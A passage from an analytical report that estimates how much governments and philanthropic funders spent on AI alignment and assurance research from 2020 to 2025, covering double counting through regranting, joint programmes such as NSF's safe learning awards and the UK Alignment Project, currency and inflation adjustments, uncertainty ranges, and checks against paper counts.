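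The original source can be hard to identify even without regranting. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have about $10 billion in Good Ventures and additional money in donor-advised funds, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation, so the grant can appear under the charity's name. Good Ventures also publishes grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and listed in its own database. All of these records should lead back to one source.

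### How health and research statisticians handle it

Funding for neglected diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis has the same structure as AI safety funding, with a few large donors, several governments and many intermediaries. The G-FINDER survey has tracked neglected-disease funding every year since 2007. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), the survey's seventeenth annual report, put the world total at $4.17 billion for 2023.

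Much of that money passes through product development partnerships, which collect money from funders and pay others to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. Policy Cures Research's *Funding flows* calls money going into an intermediary "inward" funding and money coming out "onward" funding. G-FINDER counts only one of these at a time. Its default "direct" view counts inward funding, and its "indirect" view counts onward funding. Both views include money that goes straight from a funder to a developer.

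The two views give different totals, partly because some intermediaries report little or none of their onward funding. In the example above, the direct view gives $20 million and the indirect view gives $19 million, because the fund kept $1 million. The direct view is better for showing who provides the money, and the indirect view is better for showing who finally receives it.

The netting rule follows the indirect view, which suits AI safety better than the direct view because the regranting funds publish their grants, while many of their individual donors leave no public record. Crediting the grants to their sources then recovers most of what the direct view would show.

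G-FINDER also separates real changes in funding from changes in who answers the survey. Recorded funding fell by $29 million in 2023, but it fell by $70 million after adjusting for a slight net increase in participation. A series on AI spending needs the same check, because adding a funder can raise the total without any new money. It can also turn an ordinary grant into a transfer between two funders in the series.

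The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research spending, strongly recommends that government statisticians collect figures from the laboratories, universities and other organisations that do the research, instead of from funders. A laboratory knows whether it spent the money on research, in which year, and who provided it. An organisation that passes money on to another should leave that amount out of its own research totals, so that only the final recipient reports it.

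The OECD recommends that each participant in a joint project normally report its own contribution. If one partner dominates, that partner can report the whole project as its own research, while the others report what they paid it. A consortium with its own legal identity counts as a separate performer, and every partner's contribution counts as funding to it.

Surveys of performers can still misidentify the original funder. A subcontractor may not know that its money began as a public grant, so it names the contractor as the source. Similarly, a researcher whose money came from Open Philanthropy through FAR.AI could name FAR.AI. Analysts would still need the intermediaries' accounts to trace the money back.

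The OECD uses a "net principle" for budgets. If a government institute has a gross budget of 10 million, including 3 million for research that outsiders pay for, only 7 million counts as government money, because the other 3 million is already in the outsiders' budgets. Similarly, when a central government gives money to a regional one, the statistician removes the transfer before adding the two budgets.

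### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems shows how much a small transfer can change a funder's share. NSF planned two rounds, each with up to five projects of $800,000 and four of $1.5 million, or $10 million a round.

NSF announced the first round's $10.9 million in October 2023 under the headline "NSF invests $10.9M". The announcement named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners but gave no split. The split has to come from Open Philanthropy's entry for its $5 million grant, which states that the programme "will regrant the funds". The three partners represent two sources of money, because Good Ventures is the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants.

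If Open Philanthropy's whole $5 million went into the first round, the public share of the $10.9 million is $5.9 million, or 54%, and the philanthropic share is 46%. Adding Open Philanthropy's entry to NSF's announcement counts the $5 million twice and gives $15.9 million, which is 46% too high. It also makes the public share look like 69%, because all $10.9 million appears as government money.

The split is less certain for the programme as a whole, since Open Philanthropy's entry doesn't assign its money to a round. The second deadline was in January 2024. If NSF then awarded the planned $10 million, the possibilities, in millions of dollars, are:

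| Assumption | Total | Philanthropic | Public | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, with all of the $5 million | 10.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 54% |
| First round, with half of the $5 million | 10.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 77% |
| Both rounds | 20.9 | 5.0 | 15.9 | 76% |

The federal total of about $290 million for named programmes includes the programme's $5.9 million in public money, rounded to $6 million. A full second round would add as much as $10 million, raising the federal total by about 3% but nearly tripling the programme's public money.

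NSF's award search can find the programme's awards, because NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:". The analyst should add up the award amounts rather than count the entries. Six of the 11 first-round projects involve more than one institution, so the search could return as many as 18 entries for them.

An analyst can also overcount by crediting each project in full to every funder named in its papers. NSF required the programme's grantees to acknowledge both its own support and the funds Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provided to it, so this method would count each project three times.

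NSF alone chose the projects. The foundations could observe the review and read unattributed reviews but had no vote. A study of influence might therefore treat all $10.9 million as NSF's programme, but a comparison of funding sources would still count the foundations' $5 million as philanthropic.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is harder to divide because it has at least 16 backers and only one backer's contribution is public. The British government launched it in the summer of 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

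The £27 million already includes the £15 million and the £5.6 million, so adding all three gives £47.6 million, which is 76% too high. OpenAI's own announcement gives the £5.6 million as $7.5 million, which is the same gift at about $1.34 to the pound.

UK AISI describes the backers as a coalition of government, industry and philanthropic funders. They divide roughly as follows:

- Public: UK AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR also raises private money, so counting it as public is generous.
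- Industry: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.
- Philanthropic: Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy.
- Investors: the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

The list in the government's press release leaves out the Canadian institute, so an analyst who relied on it would miss a public backer. The investors may not belong in the total, because the project offers researchers venture capital as well as grants, and an investor who buys a share of a company expects a return.

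The most that governments can have paid is £27 million minus OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is £21.4 million, or 79%. There is no firm lower limit, because none of the public backers has a published amount. Three cases give a sense of the range:

| Case | Public money, £ million | Public share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except OpenAI's gift is public | 21.4 | 79% |
| The launch money is public and the increase is private | 15.0 | 56% |
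| The other 15 backers gave equal amounts | 8.6 | 32% |

The middle case is a reasonable central estimate, though private backers may have supplied some of the launch money and public backers some of the increase. The equal-amounts case is probably too low, since the government that runs a programme usually pays more than an average share. A published figure for UK AISI's own contribution would narrow the range the most.

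It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes the value of the donated cloud computing and API credits that the project offers. The OECD leaves gifts of equipment and materials out of research totals because no money changes hands, but suggests that countries may want to record the market value of these gifts separately. If part of the £27 million is credits from Amazon Web Services, following the OECD's approach would lower the cash total and raise the public share of it.

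The £27 million also shouldn't be added in full to the AI Security Institute's £66 million budget for 2025–26 unless the institute contributed nothing to its own alignment project. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* described the money as available to fund the institute's work, which could easily suggest that it is additional. If the institute contributed the full £21.4 million, the correct total is 66 + 27 − 21.4 = £71.6 million, not £93 million.

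Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Canada's institute may also have already reported their contributions within a programme or annual total. UKRI's and ARIA's contributions are probably new to the count, because the British estimate includes only a few of their named programmes. The project should therefore have its own table of funding sources, and only contributions missing from other rows should be added to the grand total.

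None of the £27 million affects the totals for 2020 to 2025 if commitments count when a funder approves them, because the first awards came in February 2026. The £15 million announced in 2025 was a budget rather than approved awards. It's also unsafe to assume a second £27 million. The government expected a second round to open in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI now says a similar programme is unlikely that year, although it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

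### Regranting and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund is a real example of the regranting described above. In 2022, about 40% of its income came from Open Philanthropy, about half from direct donations, and roughly a tenth from other sources.

In the philanthropic series, the fund's grants for AI safety come to about $16 million over six years. If the 2022 shares held throughout, which is a guess, the money came from:

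| Original source | Share | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 40% | 6.4 |
| Direct donations | 50% | 8.0 |
| Other | 10% | 1.6 |

The possible double count is therefore $6.4 million, less than 1% of the series total of roughly $770 million. It could also be zero, because Open Philanthropy's row covers technical safety and the foundation may have filed its gifts to the fund under another programme, as it did with some of its grants to MATS. Subtracting $6.4 million without checking could make the total too low.

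Regranting by research organisations needs different treatment. The $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI for regranting counts once, in Open Philanthropy's row, because FAR.AI isn't one of the funders in the series. If FAR.AI's list of final grants turns up later, adding it would count the money twice.

Advisers pose a larger risk of double counting than regrantors. Longview moves most of its money by advising wealthy donors on which grants to make, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and makes other grants from funds it controls. A recommended grant can appear in Longview's total as money "directed" and in the donor's own records as money given. Longview's row in the series adds up to $89 million, so if a tenth of that also appears in other rows, the total is about $9 million too high. Longview could resolve this by publishing which grants it made and which it recommended.

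These transfers all run from one philanthropic source to another, so correcting for them lowers the philanthropic total without moving money between the public and philanthropic columns. Correcting for the $5 million to NSF does move money between the columns, so an analyst with limited time should check joint programmes between foundations and governments first, and then the large advisers.

### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map

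Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, maps the organisations and donors concerned with existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion and set aside $868.4 million. Her total combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections, so it measures something different from the $770 million in the philanthropic series.

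Weiss-Blatt's argument is mainly about who is behind the field. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article for Fortune, reports her case that hundreds of groups look like a broad movement but depend heavily on a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" rather than grassroots. For that purpose it makes sense to include campaign groups alongside university laboratories, and to show transfers, because a grant from one organisation to another is evidence of a connection between them.

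The figures in the philanthropic series support her point about concentration. Coefficient Giving's wider totals for 2024 and 2025 are $316 million higher than its technical totals. Adding that difference raises the series total to about $1.09 billion, with about 62% coming from Coefficient Giving. Crediting regrants to their original source would raise its share slightly. Netting lowers a total but can make a field look more dependent on its largest donor.

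The $1.09 billion total also makes Weiss-Blatt's earlier figure plausible. In November 2025 she estimated that these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The two figures may not cover the same grants or years, so the comparison is only a rough check.

The increase to $2.879 billion in under a year is too large to come from past grants alone. But adding the $1.5 billion that funders planned for 2026 and the $250 million forecast for the OpenAI Foundation to the $1.09 billion gives $2.84 billion, which is close to Weiss-Blatt's total. The closeness may be a coincidence, and it doesn't show how she built her total. Still, a figure of this size is possible without double counting if more than 60% of it is money expected in 2026. Some of that money is conditional, like the $52 million in Resolution's grant, and some may never be given.

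Setting aside $868.4 million removes the double counting if that sum consists of all the transfers between funders on the map, which the netting rule requires taking out. If it consists of projections or uncertain grants, the transfers are still in the headline figure. If it is a mixture, setting it aside only partly corrects for the transfers and for the projections or uncertain grants. The sum equals 30% of the headline figure, so it matters far more than the Long-Term Future Fund's $6.4 million.

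Other people have used her numbers to make stronger claims. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited her research in 2025 when he blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He called the funding "propaganda money" and pointed to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its harms. A funding total can't show what caused that difference, and this one is a poor measure of spending on persuasion because around $510 million of the $1.09 billion probably paid for research.

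Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of a technology with enormous potential. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field is more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. He also argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the extinction risks that concern the donors. That is a reasonable objection to Sacks's explanation of public opinion, but it doesn't affect Weiss-Blatt's point about where the money comes from.

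To compare her map with the series, an analyst would remove the projections and every grant whose recipient is another funder on the map. The remaining grants for 2020 to 2025 should come to about $1.1 billion if both cover the same field. A much higher figure would mean that the list still includes some transfers between funders, or that the series has missed some donors.

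## A worked estimate for 2020 to 2025

Governments spent roughly $690 million on named programmes of alignment and assurance research between 2020 and 2025, and philanthropic funders spent roughly $410 million. Philanthropy paid for about 88% of the alignment research, and governments paid for about 94% of the assurance research. These shares come from one rule for sorting the money. A narrower or broader rule doesn't change the alignment share but changes most of the other results.

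The table shows central values in millions of dollars, with low and high values in brackets.

| Year | Public, alignment | Public, assurance | Public, overlap | Philanthropic, alignment | Philanthropic, assurance | Philanthropic, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 (0–6) | 32 (19–54) | 24 (12–36) | 8 (5–12) | 0 | 8 (5–10) |
| 2021 | 0 (0–6) | 42 (25–71) | 18 (9–27) | 17 (11–26) | 3 (1–5) | 14 (10–18) |
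| 2022 | 0 (0–6) | 63 (37–105) | 5 (3–8) | 34 (22–53) | 4 (2–8) | 30 (21–38) |
| 2023 | 5 (0–15) | 80 (47–134) | 49 (27–54) | 30 (20–47) | 5 (2–10) | 41 (29–52) |
| 2024 | 6 (0–19) | 70 (41–117) | 87 (53–97) | 19 (12–29) | 5 (2–9) | 47 (33–59) |
| 2025 | 8 (4–23) | 75 (44–125) | 129 (104–149) | 39 (25–60) | 7 (4–15) | 98 (68–124) |
| Total | 19 (4–73) | 361 (214–605) | 312 (206–370) | 147 (95–226) | 23 (12–46) | 238 (166–301) |

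Public overlap spending grew from a tiny amount in 2022 to $129 million in 2025. The British AI Security Institute accounts for $173 million of the $312 million in that column, so the growth mostly reflects the British government setting up that institute.

### Scope and instalments

The estimate covers research, including safety institutes' in-house research. It excludes policy work, training and events as far as the records allow. It also excludes company money, donated computing and anything from the OpenAI Foundation. All years are calendar years, except for the DARPA guesses, which stay in the year the budget books suggest because shifting them by three months would not make them more accurate.

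Multi-year awards need different treatment here than in the philanthropic series, which put each award in the year of approval. Most of the public money is annual budgets. Comparing one year of a government budget with several years of grants would favour philanthropy, especially in 2025, when philanthropic giving nearly tripled. So the estimate spreads awards on both sides:

- Philanthropic awards count in two equal yearly instalments, the first in the year of approval. FAR.AI's large grant runs for three years and some small grants last only months, so two is a compromise.
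- Public programmes with a fixed total count in four equal instalments. The exceptions are TRAILS, which has a published term of five years, and BRAID, which runs past 2025 and gets an assumed six years from 2022.
- Safeguarded AI counts at what ARIA actually paid, since the agency's accounts give yearly amounts.

Applying the two-instalment rule requires a figure for 2019, so the estimate assumes that philanthropic research funding that year equalled 2020's. The rule adds about $8 million from 2019 awards and moves $108 million of 2025 awards to 2026. The philanthropic total is therefore $409 million, compared with the roughly $510 million that funders committed to research over the same years. The public total falls less, from $741 million to $693 million.

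### Exchange rates and inflation

The estimate converts each instalment at the average exchange rate for its own year. Rates for 2022 to 2025 come from the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates*. Pound and euro rates for 2020 and 2021 come from *U.S. Dollars to U.K. Pound Sterling Spot Exchange Rate* and *U.S. Dollars to Euro Spot Exchange Rate* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Other published averages would also be suitable. According to the IRS's *Translating foreign currency into U.S. dollars*, the agency has no official rate and generally accepts any posted rate that a taxpayer uses consistently.

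The Federal Reserve quotes the pound and the euro in US dollars per unit, but the Canadian dollar, the Singapore dollar and the won in units per US dollar. Converting Canada's C$10 million for 2025 therefore means dividing by 1.3973, which gives $7.2 million. Multiplying by mistake would give $14 million, nearly twice as much.

The table is in current dollars so that readers can compare its figures with announcements. Multiplying an older amount by the 2025 price index and dividing by the index for its own year converts it to 2025 dollars. With FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, the multiplier for 2020 is 128.986 ÷ 105.377, or 1.22. The multipliers for 2021 to 2024 are 1.17, 1.09, 1.05 and 1.03.

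Adjusting for inflation raises the public total from $693 million to $734 million and the philanthropic total from $409 million to $431 million. The ratio between them stays at 1.7. An index for federal non-defence spending would raise the 2021 multiplier from 1.17 to 1.19, which makes no practical difference.

### Public money in 2025

The 2025 estimate of public spending has nine programme lines, plus one for unidentified alignment grants that may exist within NSF's general programmes. Amounts are in millions of dollars unless another currency is shown.

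| Line | Calculation | Central | Low | High | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £62.0M × 1.3192 | 81.8 | 67.6 | 81.8 | 8.2 alignment, 73.6 overlap |
| DARPA, five programmes | 16 + 16 + 7 + 7 + 7 | 53.0 | 26.5 | 79.5 | 30 assurance, 23 overlap |
| EU named projects | €14.5M × 1.1306 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 49.2 | Assurance |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £11.5M × 1.3192 | 15.2 | 11.4 | 19.0 | Overlap |
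| Responsible AI UK and BRAID | £10.4M × 1.3192 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 13.7 | Assurance |
| NIST, safety institute | Ceiling for the year | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.5 | Overlap |
| Singapore and South Korea | S$6.25M ÷ 1.3065 + ₩6bn ÷ 1,421 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 | Assurance |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10M ÷ 1.3973 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 | Overlap |
| NSF, TRAILS and safe learning | 4.0 + 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 | Assurance |
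| NSF, hidden alignment grants | Not found | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | Alignment |
| Total | | 211.8 | 129.2 | 310.0 | |

ARIA's £11.5 million is a quarter of its 2024–25 payments plus three-quarters of its 2025–26 payments. The institute's £62 million comes from the same conversion.

By category, the lines add up like this:

Alignment = 8.2

Assurance = 30.0 + 16.4 + 13.7 + 9.0 + 5.5 = 74.6

Overlap = 73.6 + 23.0 + 15.2 + 10.0 + 7.2 = 129.0

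The lines already exclude the double counts identified earlier in NSF's safe learning awards, NIST's payments to TRAILS and the British institute's small grants.

The low and high values are based on evidence where it exists. The institute's low value is based on the assumption that it underspent by about 17%, as ARIA did. The low value for Responsible AI UK and BRAID includes half of the first and none of the second. The high value for NSF includes an assumed full second round of safe learning awards, and the high value for NIST is based on the assumption that the institute received the whole increase in the agency's AI research budget.

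Other ranges are set by convention. The ranges for DARPA and Canada extend 50% above and below the central value, and ARIA's extends 25%. The EU and Asian amounts range from a third of the central value to three times that value, because they were accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The range for hidden NSF grants goes up to 1% of the agency's AI budget.

### Philanthropic money in 2025

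The research share is 85% of Open Philanthropy's technical grants and half of everyone else's. For commitments, that gives:

2025 research = 0.85 × 157 + 0.5 × 165 = 216.0

2024 research = 0.85 × 46 + 0.5 × 68 = 73.1

2025 instalments = ½ × 216.0 + ½ × 73.1 = 144.5

Alignment alone accounts for 27% of the $144.5 million, or $39.0 million. As before, assurance alone gets half of the Schmidt Sciences safety programme and one twenty-first of Open Philanthropy's technical money. Those shares come to $12.5 million of the 2025 commitments and $2.2 million of the 2024 commitments, which gives instalments of $7.3 million. The remaining $98.2 million is overlap between alignment and assurance.

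If the possible double counts at the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview are real, the 2025 figure is about $3 million too high. The estimate doesn't subtract this unconfirmed amount, which is small compared with the width of the range.

The ranges come from two judgements, how much of the money paid for research and how much of the research was alignment. The earlier six-year range of $390 million to $630 million is about 24% either side of the central figure. The alignment share could plausibly be between 20% and 40%, which is 26% below or 48% above the central 27%. When two uncertain quantities are multiplied, their percentage errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, provided they are independent. This gives 35% below and 54% above:

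Low = 39.0 × (1 − √(0.24² + 0.26²)) = 25

High = 39.0 × (1 + √(0.24² + 0.48²)) = 60

The overlap range uses the same method, with a share of 55% to 75% instead of the central 68%. The assurance range is simply half to double the central value, because so much of it depends on how Schmidt Sciences' 27 projects are divided.

### Why the low values don't simply add up

The low values of the public lines for 2025 add up to $129 million, and the high values to $310 million. The true total would be as low as $129 million only if every line were at its low value. *Accounting for uncertainty in aggregated emissions* (Galloway, 2025) makes this point about adding up the effects of Scottish climate policies, and calls the result a "bounding box" that does not show which totals are likely.

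The probability of the extremes depends on how "low" and "high" are defined. The IPCC's *Uncertainties*, the UN climate panel's guidance for national emissions inventories, defines an expert's low and high values as each excluding 2.5% of the possibilities. By that definition, one line has a one in 40 chance of falling below its low value. If the lines are independent, the chance that two both do so is one in 1,600, and the chance that all nine do is negligible. Some estimates will turn out too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

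The IPCC's rule for a sum of independent quantities is to square the errors, add them and take the square root. A slightly longer formula also handles errors that tend to go the same way:

Error in total = √((1 − ρ) × sum of squared errors + ρ × square of summed errors)

Each error is the gap between a line's central value and its low (or high) value, and ρ is the correlation between any two lines. If ρ is 0, the formula is the IPCC's rule. If ρ is 1, it is equivalent to adding up all the low values or all the high ones.

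For the public total, the low-side gaps sum to 82.6 and their squares sum to 1,201. The high-side gaps sum to 98.2 and their squares sum to 2,196.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, ρ = 0 | 177 | 259 |
| Partly shared errors, ρ = 0.3 | 158 | 278 |
| Fully shared errors, ρ = 1 | 129 | 310 |

The estimate uses a correlation of 0.3, the default in a handbook from the US Defense Department and NASA, which is cited in the *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* by GAO, Congress's auditors. GAO advises never ignoring correlation, because ignoring it makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Overstating the uncertainty is expensive too. GAO cites research showing that if an agency budgets each programme at its 80th percentile, an amount the cost has a one in five chance of exceeding, its total budget may be above the 95th percentile.

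The DARPA line covers five programmes, each with a guessed cost that could be wrong by half. If the five errors were independent, the $53 million total would have a range of about $40 million to $66 million. But all the guesses come from one sample of older programmes, mostly in cyber security, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. If AI programmes cost half as much as those did, the total could be as low as $26.5 million. The estimate therefore treats the five programmes as a single line with a single error.

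Coding errors are shared in the same way. If a coder decides that a study of fairness in hiring isn't assurance research, the figures for NSF, the British research councils, the EU and probably Singapore and South Korea all fall. Checking more grants won't average out the error, because the same definition applies to each. Treating the errors in those four lines as fully shared and the rest as independent gives a range of $169 million to $272 million, close to the result with a correlation of 0.3.

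The same assumptions recur from year to year. If the assumed research share of philanthropic grants is too high in 2023, it is probably too high in 2024 as well. The bottom row of the main table therefore adds up the low values and the high values within each column.

Some errors offset each other. If more of the philanthropic research was alignment, less of it was overlap, because overlap is whatever remains. The 2025 total is therefore less uncertain than the range of $97 million to $199 million found by adding the three low values and the three high values. For a similar case, household fuel use calculated by subtracting other uses from a national total, the IPCC suggests attaching the uncertainty to the better-known total. That approach gives a range of $110 million to $179 million for philanthropic research in 2025.

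Lopsided ranges cause a smaller problem. The EU line has a central value of $16.4 million but could be as high as $49.2 million, so its average is higher than its most likely value. Galloway recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each line from a triangular distribution (one that peaks at the central value and falls to zero at the low and high ones), adds up the draws and repeats this thousands of times. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its low, central and high values. Adding these means gives $217 million for the public total, $5 million more than the sum of the central values.

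All these ranges may be too narrow. GAO warns that experts identify at best 70% of the possible range and suggests treating their low and high values as the 15th and 85th percentiles. Most of the ranges above are judgements of this kind, so the true figure for any one line could easily fall outside its range.

### The same money under three rules

The figures so far use the fractional rule. The narrow rule counts a project only if its description names misalignment as the danger, then sorts it by technique. The broad rule counts all research on robustness or trustworthy AI as assurance, whatever danger it addresses, including ordinary grants outside the named programmes.

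Three items of public spending pass the narrow test. The first is the British institute's alignment work, which gets 10% of the institute's budget. The second is its testing of autonomous systems, one of its four risk areas. If each area gets a quarter of the budget and the alignment money comes out of this area's quarter, the testing gets 15%. The third is Safeguarded AI, which counts as assurance because it uses formal proof. No US programme passes, because none had misalignment as its main target.

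Most of the philanthropic money passes the test, because 20 of the 21 topics in Open Philanthropy's call concern systems with the wrong goal. Four of those 20 use robustness techniques, so a matching share of the funder's technical money moves from the overlap category to assurance under both the narrow and broad rules.

The broad rule replaces three sets of named programmes with estimates of all trustworthy AI research, so that nothing counts twice:

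- **NSF:** 12.5% of a $550 million AI budget, or about $69 million a year.
- **British research councils:** 12.5% of £1 billion, spread over six years, or about £21 million a year.
- **EU:** 12.5% of the €1 billion the Commission aims to invest in AI each year, halved because much of the money pays for adopting technology. That is €62.5 million a year from 2021.

On the philanthropic side, the rule adds the $20 million of research guessed to be in the ten foundations' 2023 announcement. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

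| Rule | Research | Public, 2020–25 | Philanthropic, 2020–25 | Public-to-philanthropic ratio, 2020–25 | Ratio, 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alignment | 19 | 147 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Narrow | Assurance | 17 | 43 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Narrow | Overlap | 29 | 196 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Fractional | Alignment | 19 | 147 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Fractional | Assurance | 361 | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Fractional | Overlap | 312 | 238 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
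| Broad | Alignment | 19 | 147 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Broad | Assurance | 1,116 | 86 | 13 | 8 |
| Broad | Overlap | 295 | 196 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The alignment rows are identical because they contain only work that addresses an alignment danger with an alignment technique, and none of the rules reclassifies that work. Counting all work that mentions misalignment as alignment means adding up the three narrow rows, which gives $65 million of public money and $386 million of philanthropic money.

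The narrow figures may overstate philanthropic spending. About half of Open Philanthropy's technical money in 2024 went to benchmarks for AI agents, and a benchmark that measures what an agent can do need not address misalignment. But even if half of the philanthropic overlap money failed the test, $98 million would remain, more than three times the public amount.

Averaging the three rules would be wrong because they answer different questions. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's *Understanding and measuring uncertainty*, a guide for British government analysts, suggests presenting separate scenarios when the uncertainties are hard to separate and nobody knows how likely each outcome is. Scenarios therefore suit the disagreement over what counts as assurance better than a probability distribution does.

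### The assumptions that matter most

The alignment ratio depends most on how much of the British institute's budget is counted as alignment research. Raising that share from a tenth to a quarter increases public alignment spending from $19 million to $48 million and the ratio from 0.13 to 0.33. The toolkit recommends break-even analysis in cases like this, which means finding how far an assumption has to move to change the answer. For governments to match philanthropy on alignment, 77% of the budget would have to go to alignment research, and the institute's published work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rules that out.

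Alignment grants hidden in NSF's general programmes could more plausibly change the result. If the institute's share stays at a tenth, these grants would have to total about $21 million a year for the two sides to be equal. That is 3.9% of NSF's AI budget, or nearly a third of its estimated spending on trustworthy AI. This seems unlikely, but nobody has screened the awards closely enough to rule it out. China's public spending, which the estimate leaves out, could also change the result.

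The assurance ratio under the broad rule depends most on the share of European AI money that counts as assurance research. Counting only the named projects lowers the public total to about $840 million, while counting 15% of the full €1 billion a year raises it to about $1.6 billion. The ratio ranges from 10 to 19, so governments lead in both cases, though by different margins. The European share matters much less under the fractional rule, where tripling the EU's named projects adds only $33 million to 2025.

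Whether philanthropy or the public sector spent more on research in 2025 depends on how many instalments each award is split into. With two, philanthropy spent $145 million and the public sector spent $212 million. With three, philanthropy's figure falls to $119 million. If every award counts in full in the year it was approved, philanthropy's figure is $216 million and the public figure falls to about $152 million, because several programmes approved before 2025 drop out. Counting awards this way has less effect on the six-year comparison, lowering the overall ratio from 1.7 to about 1.5.

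### Which results survive a change of rule

Philanthropy outspends governments on alignment research by nearly eight to one under all three rules. It spends more even at the extremes of the ranges, where the lowest philanthropic figure is $95 million and the highest public figure is $73 million. Philanthropy also spends more on alignment than on assurance under every rule, but the gap is much smaller under the broad rule, at $147 million to $86 million.

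Governments outspend philanthropy on assurance by 16 to one under the fractional rule and 13 to one under the broad rule, but philanthropy outspends governments by more than two to one under the narrow rule. Philanthropy funds most research that tests or proves the behaviour of a system that might have the wrong goal, while governments fund the great majority of research on whether ordinary systems work dependably. The common view that governments pay for assurance is therefore right only about the second kind of research. Under the narrow rule, governments spend almost the same on assurance as on alignment, which contradicts the view that they prefer assurance.

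Whether governments or philanthropies provided more of the overlap money also depends on the counting rule. Governments provided more under the fractional and broad rules and far less under the narrow one. Their lead under the fractional rule is uncertain, because the public range of $206 million to $370 million and the philanthropic range of $166 million to $301 million share most of their values. Overall spending follows the same pattern, with a public-to-philanthropic ratio of 0.17 under the narrow rule, 1.7 under the fractional rule and 3.3 under the broad rule.

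The overlap category is large enough to weaken even the firmest result. If all the overlap money under the fractional rule counted as alignment, governments would have spent $331 million on alignment and philanthropy $386 million, a difference well within the ranges. The eight-to-one ratio is probably closer to the truth, because much of the public overlap money pays for testing whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, which few people would call alignment research. Determining how much closer would require a breakdown of the British institute's spending by team, since the institute accounts for over half of the public overlap money.

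## Checking the estimate against papers, staff and applications

Papers, staff lists and grant applications offer a check on the dollar figures because they don't come from budgets. Researchers are split among alignment, assurance and overlap work in almost the same proportions as philanthropic money. Paper counts match the estimate less closely and suggest that it misses a lot of public money in China and continental Europe, though probably not enough to change who pays for most alignment research.

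### Papers by country

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO counts research that helps AI systems work as intended in the real world with few harmful side effects. It groups robustness, explainability, bias, testing, verification and alignment with human values into one category and leaves out most privacy research. Analysts labelled some articles by hand. The team then wrote keyword rules and similar tests, kept those with a precision of at least 74%, and used them to train a classifier that sorted the English-language AI articles in its database.

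ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. It groups them in a single category, so we can't tell how many were about alignment, but article counts can be compared with public funding by country. The article counts below come from ETO's Research Almanac and cover 2019 to 2024. The funding figures cover named programmes from 2020 to 2025.

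| Country | Articles | Named programmes, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 288 |
| China | 6,772 | Not counted |
| Germany | 2,588 | EU programmes only |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 334 |
| India | 2,327 | Not counted |
| Canada | 1,486 | 8 |

Britain has 21% as many articles as the United States but more money in named programmes. The AI Security Institute explains much of this, since testing models probably produces few academic papers. Without the institute, the British figure is $142 million. The American figure rises to $664 million when NSF's ordinary grants are included, and $142 million is 21% of that, the same as the ratio for articles. The exact match is a coincidence, because the British figure still leaves out ordinary grants.

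China is the biggest gap in the estimate. The American total is about $56,000 of public money per article, and at that rate China's articles would represent $380 million. The true figure may well be lower, because research probably costs less in China and companies such as Tencent and Alibaba wrote some of the articles. Even at $380 million, about a third of the money would have to be for alignment for governments to match philanthropic spending on alignment.

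ETO's figures are a poor guide to change over time. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* attributed 40% of about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022 to American authors, or roughly 12,000 articles. The next edition attributed 30% of 45,000 to them, or roughly 13,500, and the latest attributes 21%, or 11,829. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so a period that drops 2018 and adds 2024 should contain more American articles. Something in the data must have changed between editions, perhaps the classifier or the records of where authors work.

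### Papers by topic

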